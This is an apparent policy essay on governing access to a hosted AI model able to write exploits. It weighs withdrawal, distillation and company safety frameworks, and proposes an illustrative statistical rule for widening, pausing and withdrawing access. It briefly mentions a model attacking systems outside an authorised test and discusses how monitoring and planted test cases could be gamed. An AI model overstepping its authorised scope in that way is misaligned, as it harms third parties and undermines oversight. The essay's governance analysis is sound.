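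People keep a model's outputs after it is withdrawn, so an exploit that an attacker wrote with the model still works. This also makes the effect of a withdrawal hard to measure. Doctors have diagnosed PML up to six months after patients stopped taking natalizumab, and attacks prepared with a model could likewise appear long after its withdrawal. Continued attacks therefore don't rule out that the model contributed to them.

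Copied answers can also help to train another model, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. A thousand accounts that each asked 500 questions a day would have collected 1.5 million answers from Fable 5 in its first three days. Switching the model off stops the collection but does not undo the copying already done. Safeguards give some lasting protection. When Fable 5 passes a hacking question to Opus 4.8, the copier gets the weaker model's answer, so a model trained on those answers should learn less about hacking than one trained on answers from Mythos 5.

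Access is hardest to withdraw when a model's weights have been published, because the developer can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies can be used indefinitely, whereas patients eventually use up their supply of a drug after it leaves the market.

Defenders, by contrast, lose access at once. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find and fix flaws, while anyone who had copied an exploit or a list of flaws kept their copy. If a model has already leaked to attackers, withdrawing it from everyone could leave defenders worse off. The first restoration of access, on June 26, reduced that problem for the American organisations on Lutnick's list, but the foreign partners waited longer.

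Some customers will also remember the shutdown. Nolan quotes politicians in France and Britain who took it as proof that their countries should not rely on AI that a foreign government can turn off. Businesses that expect another interruption have a reason to switch to open-weight models run on their own machines, because no developer or regulator could withdraw them.

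## A rule for widening and withdrawing access, worked through

Before June 2026, nobody had written down what evidence would lead to Fable 5 being taken offline or brought back. Developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI promise in theirs to learn from use, but they don't specify how much evidence of misuse would change who gets access. A numerical rule would settle that in advance, though the numbers turn out to be fragile.

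### What current frameworks commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers risks that the company considers catastrophic. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it describes its safeguards, discusses how well they work and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It does not specify how many incidents or jailbreaks would make it tighten safeguards or narrow access. The policy's numerical triggers, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, concern automated AI research. The policy has no threshold for hacking ability because Anthropic keeps its cyber tiers in a separate framework.

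An older, non-binding plan that Anthropic (2026) has kept on its website comes closer to a rule about use. In October 2024, the company said it intended to regularly update its classifiers with data from monitoring, bug bounties and incident response, and to adjust safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the value of their work. It didn't say how much evidence either step would take.

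OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to choose a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet, but the main text gives no figure for any threshold. If OpenAI later finds "reasonable evidence" that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. In May, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach, but it may have changed since. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first such rating, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

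OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements. When the company accepts a risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". The framework's rules on assessing and reducing risk don't set a specific number of incidents, though these conditions would be a natural place for one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and reports that Google DeepMind builds its framework around levels of capability. A model reaches the first cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the definition doesn't include a number. The paper also quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, in which Measure 4.1 calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that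 the model hasn't reached. Companies must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates of risk, so they could apparently satisfy this measure with test scores, without counting incidents.

It is reasonable to rely on capabilities because companies can at least test them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a threshold stated as a level of risk measures the right thing but is hard to apply, because nobody can estimate future risks reliably. The forum wants incident reports to inform companies' threat models, but it lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to decide that an AI model has crossed a threshold.

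*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, but one of the main findings was that the frameworks were vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions. Outsiders therefore struggle to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it said. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the study came out, so the 34% doesn't describe the current version.

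Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that when risk reaches a set level, the company must show that its controls have reached a matching level. The rule below similarly pairs two numbers, the harm that people will tolerate and the share of harm that monitoring detects.

### An illustrative rule

This rule applies to a hosted model that can write working exploits and that 200 vetted organisations already use. No company or regulator has adopted the rule, and all its numbers are examples.

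| Part of the rule | Illustrative setting |
|---|---|
| Moderate harm | An intrusion that one victim can repair within days, using an exploit the model wrote. Limit: 60 a quarter |
| Serious harm | An attack with the model's help that stops an essential service, such as a hospital, for over a day. Limit: 2 a quarter |
| Catastrophe | An attack with the model's help that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Limit: 0.001 a quarter, or one in 250 years |
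| Monitoring | Must detect at least 30% of moderate incidents, measured with planted cases |
| Widening | Once a quarter, to similar users, by no more than the step-size formula allows, and only after the model passes set tests |
| Pause (no new users) | 11 detected moderate incidents in a quarter, or 1 serious one |
| Withdrawal (the last group admitted loses access) | 26 detected moderate incidents in a quarter, or 3 serious ones |
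| Withdrawal from everyone | One catastrophe, or a jailbreak at the top of the severity scale that no narrower block can stop |
| Outside access to data | An independent reviewer sees the logs and planted cases; the public sees the limits, counts and detection rate |

The limits cover all users together because the victims are mostly outsiders, and it makes no difference to them how many customers the developer has. A developer might prefer a limit per customer, since the benefits also grow with the number of customers. But 60 intrusions among 1,200 organisations is one for every 20, and at that rate 20,000 organisations could cause 1,000 intrusions a quarter without breaking a per-customer limit.

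Whoever sets the limits is judging how much harm is acceptable, and should be able to defend that judgement. If a moderate intrusion does $1 million of damage on average, a limit of 60 intrusions a quarter allows up to $60 million of damage in that time, and the patches and other benefits should be worth more than that.

Incidents count even if the user meant no harm, as when a model attacks a system outside an authorised test. Each incident counts toward the quarter in which it happened. Several of Anthropic's 2026 incidents took months to discover, so the developer would have to correct old counts as it learned more. It would also have to reverse any widening of access that the corrected count would have blocked.

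For monitoring, the developer should use the lower end of the range of catch rates that its planted cases support. If it plants 200 cases, it has to catch at least 74 (37%) to be reasonably sure that the true catch rate is at least 30%. Good monitoring also adds computing overhead, about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, according to Constantin.

The independent reviewer could work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited cases, such as when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. But its conditions for choosing reviewers would suit this rule well. Reviewers can't have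 a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they are allowed to publish their criticisms.

### How large a step the record supports

Suppose a quarter passes with no detected incidents and the developer then multiplies access by *k*. By the rule of three, corrected for a detection sensitivity of *s*, the record is compatible with up to 3*k*/*s* incidents in the next quarter. If *T* is the limit, the developer needs:

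3*k*/*s* ≤ *T*, which means *k* ≤ *T* × *s* / 3

For moderate harm, with *T* = 60 and *s* = 0.3, the developer could widen access at most sixfold in one step, from 200 organisations to 1,200.

A quiet quarter supports some widening only if *T* × *s* is more than 3. If monitoring detects 30% of incidents, the limit must be above 10 incidents a quarter. If the limit is below 10, one quiet quarter can't even show that existing access is within it.

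Serious harm is in this position. Monitoring should detect more of it, because a hospital that closes for a day makes the news, although investigators may not trace the attack to a model. With *s* = 0.8 and a limit of 2, the formula gives 0.53 for a quiet quarter. Results from quiet quarters at the same level of access add together, so a full quiet year would give 2.1 and support doubling access.

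For a catastrophe, with a limit of 0.001, the formula gives about 0.0003 even if everyone would notice. The developer would need 3,000 quiet quarters, or 750 years, to justify the access that its 200 organisations already have. A quiet record is useless here, and the case for widening has to rest on three other kinds of evidence:

- **Capability tests:** the model, with its safeguards off, fails at the steps an attacker would need for a catastrophic attack.
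- **Safeguard tests:** outside testers spend a fixed number of hours on the safeguards and find no jailbreak above level 2 on the severity scale.
- **Substitutes:** the best public tools do as well on the same hard targets, at similar speed and cost.

Capability tests or a comparison with substitutes could be enough alone to justify widening access. Safeguard tests can miss a jailbreak, so a developer that relies on them should also show that it would notice a breach and cut off the user quickly.

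The developer should set the pass marks before testing. Anthropic has done this at least once. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat all its bug-bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged the result itself, and nobody's access depended on it, but the example shows that a company can commit to a standard for its tests months ahead.

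The sixfold step is therefore a ceiling, which applies only once the evidence on rarer harms is good enough. It is also a fragile number:

| Limit per quarter (*T*) | *s* = 0.06 | *s* = 0.15 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 240 | 4.8 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 80 |

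The first column of results uses the share of drug reactions that doctors reported in the median study. If AI monitoring were that poor, the step would shrink from sixfold to 1.2-fold, which would add 40 organisations. People could reasonably disagree about whether to tolerate 15 or 240 moderate intrusions a quarter, and that choice alone changes the step from 1.5-fold to 24-fold.

Mistakes about *s* are more dangerous because the developer may not know it has made one. Suppose it catches 60% of its planted cases and widens access twelvefold, but real attackers are more skilful than its testers and it catches only 32% of them. The same quarter with no detected incidents is then compatible with about 112 incidents after the widening, nearly double the limit.

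The formula also relies on the same assumptions as the rule of three. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier for one organisation's days, the step would shrink from a factor of 6 to 0.6. The formula doesn't apply if the new users are members of the public.

The formula is better at ruling out large steps than at choosing between small ones. Even the largest increase in the table, from 200 organisations to 16,000, falls far short of opening access to millions of anonymous subscribers.

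### What happens when monitoring finds something

Most quarters will have at least one detected incident. The 3 in the formula then becomes a larger number from standard statistical tables, such as 4.7 for one incident or 9.2 for four. The table uses *T* = 60 and *s* = 0.3.

| Moderate incidents detected | Most incidents compatible with that count | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.8 |
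| 4 | 31 | 2 |
| 8 | 48 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 61 | Pause |

The pause trigger is 11 because that is the lowest count at which the total could plausibly exceed the limit. The withdrawal trigger is 26, the count at which the developer can be 95% confident that the total exceeds the limit. From 11 to 25, the evidence is unclear and access stays where it is.

Suppose the developer has a quiet first quarter and expands access from 200 organisations to 1,200. In the second quarter it detects 4 incidents, so it may double access to about 2,400. In the third it detects 12 and has to stop expanding. Its best estimate is 40 incidents in all, which is within the limit, but the true number could be as high as 65.

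This will sometimes frustrate a developer that has done nothing wrong. A true total of 30 a quarter, half the limit, would still have a 29% chance of triggering a pause in any given quarter. In return, a total right at the limit would have a 97% chance of triggering one. Nobody loses access during a pause, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. Withdrawal is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence, though someone who cared more about victims than about customers could reasonably set the withdrawal trigger at 18, where the best estimate reaches the limit.

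The developer can act as soon as the count of incidents reaches eleven. Checking the count daily doesn't create extra false alarms, because the count can only rise during the quarter. The developer could add a sequential test to catch a sudden surge sooner.

### What each view would change

Most developers would object to the step limit. It would have prevented Anthropic from expanding access from about 200 organisations to the general public in a week, as it did with Fable 5. They would let a good test result replace the quiet quarter. The rule already allows this for catastrophes, but tests are a poorer replacement for moderate harms because only the count includes attacks that no tester thought of. Developers should find the pause and withdrawal triggers easier to accept, since they already say they will correct mistakes after release.

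People who put the burden of proof on those restricting access would count as harm only the incidents that wouldn't have happened without the model. If the ratio from the earlier hospital example applied (4 additional break-ins among 30 that involved the model), a limit of 60 additional intrusions would allow 450 intrusions that involved the model, and the largest step would be 45-fold instead of sixfold. This change matters more than almost any other, and it depends on a ratio that nobody can measure well. A compromise would be to count every incident that involves the model except those in which it did tasks that public tools demonstrably do just as well.

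They would also give each restriction an expiry date. The rule as written lets a developer keep a restriction forever by never applying to widen access. The restriction could lapse after two quarters unless the developer shows, with new tests, that the model still does something dangerous that public tools don't. Clozapine's blood-test rule might have ended decades earlier under such a condition.

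Supporters of outside oversight could accept every number in the table but want someone other than the developer to choose them. A developer that sets its own limit, measures its own detection rate and confirms its own incidents can bias the result in its favor at each of those points. These supporters would have a regulator set the limits and approve each step in writing, and an independent team plant the cases. The regulator should have to follow the rule too, and a government that uses the model shouldn't be able to block wider access to protect its own supply.

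### Whether companies and attackers would game the rule

People can game a published threshold. A developer close to the pause trigger might decide that its eleventh intrusion was too minor to count, or plant easy cases to raise its measured detection rate. A competitor might submit false reports to cause a pause. Attackers who know that a quiet quarter leads to wider access might hold off until access widens.

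The simplest way to game the rule would be to monitor less, and the rule guards against that fairly well. If the developer that detected 12 incidents with a detection rate of 30% had cut its monitoring in half, it would have detected about 6. But its planted cases would show a detection rate of 15%, and at that rate 6 detected incidents are compatible with up to 79 in all, which is more than before. Better monitoring raises the pause trigger, from 11 incidents to 21 at a detection rate of 50%, so a company isn't punished merely for finding more of the incidents that were already there.

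This protection depends on honest planted cases, so outsiders should design them and keep them secret, though the limits can be public. An outsider should also confirm or reject each reported incident, which would deal with both false reports and convenient reclassification. Patient attackers are harder to stop because they don't show up in the count until they act, which is another reason to keep the steps small.

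Anthropic objected to fixed thresholds for a different reason when it dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in 2024. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. This is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a weaker reason not to specify the harm in advance, because a hospital closure is the same harm whichever test the developer uses. The developer could be allowed to revise its limits for future quarters if it publishes its reasons, but not for a quarter that has already begun.

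Vague commitments are easy to game too. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" can always say it did. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance at least makes it visible when a company weakens its standards.

### Whether rivals make waiting too costly

Even if every quarter were quiet, sixfold steps would take nine months to get from 200 organisations to about 43,000. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, so a rival could publish a comparable model before the developer had finished, and defenders would have gained little from the wait. With monthly checks and a limit of 20, the developer could double access each month, but this would save only about one month overall, and each count would miss incidents that take months to discover.

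Both companies have written this worry into their policies. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now promises to delay mainly for models able to automate AI research, and only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

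These are better conditions than a general appeal to competition, but having stronger safeguards than the least careful company is a low standard if that company has almost none. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

The illustrative rule's test of substitutes could cover rivals' models. When a rival releases a comparable model, the developer would have 30 days to run both models on the same hard targets. It could then lift the restriction on the tasks that the rival's model does equally well, and keep it on the rest. A forecast of a release wouldn't count. The developer's managers shouldn't make this decision alone, and Anthropic has a useful precedent. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report when an argument about other companies' models plays a major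 part in a decision to go ahead.

Companies can also wait more often than the objection implies. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did this even though OpenAI's best model was roughly level with its own. Amodei doesn't think one company's restraint is enough, and he wants legislation to slow frontier development across the industry. He also thinks good practices can spread without legislation, because job candidates who choose an employer for its safety record give other companies a reason to copy its practices. A published rule for access would be easy to copy, and if companies shared one, much of the disadvantage of adopting it first would disappear.
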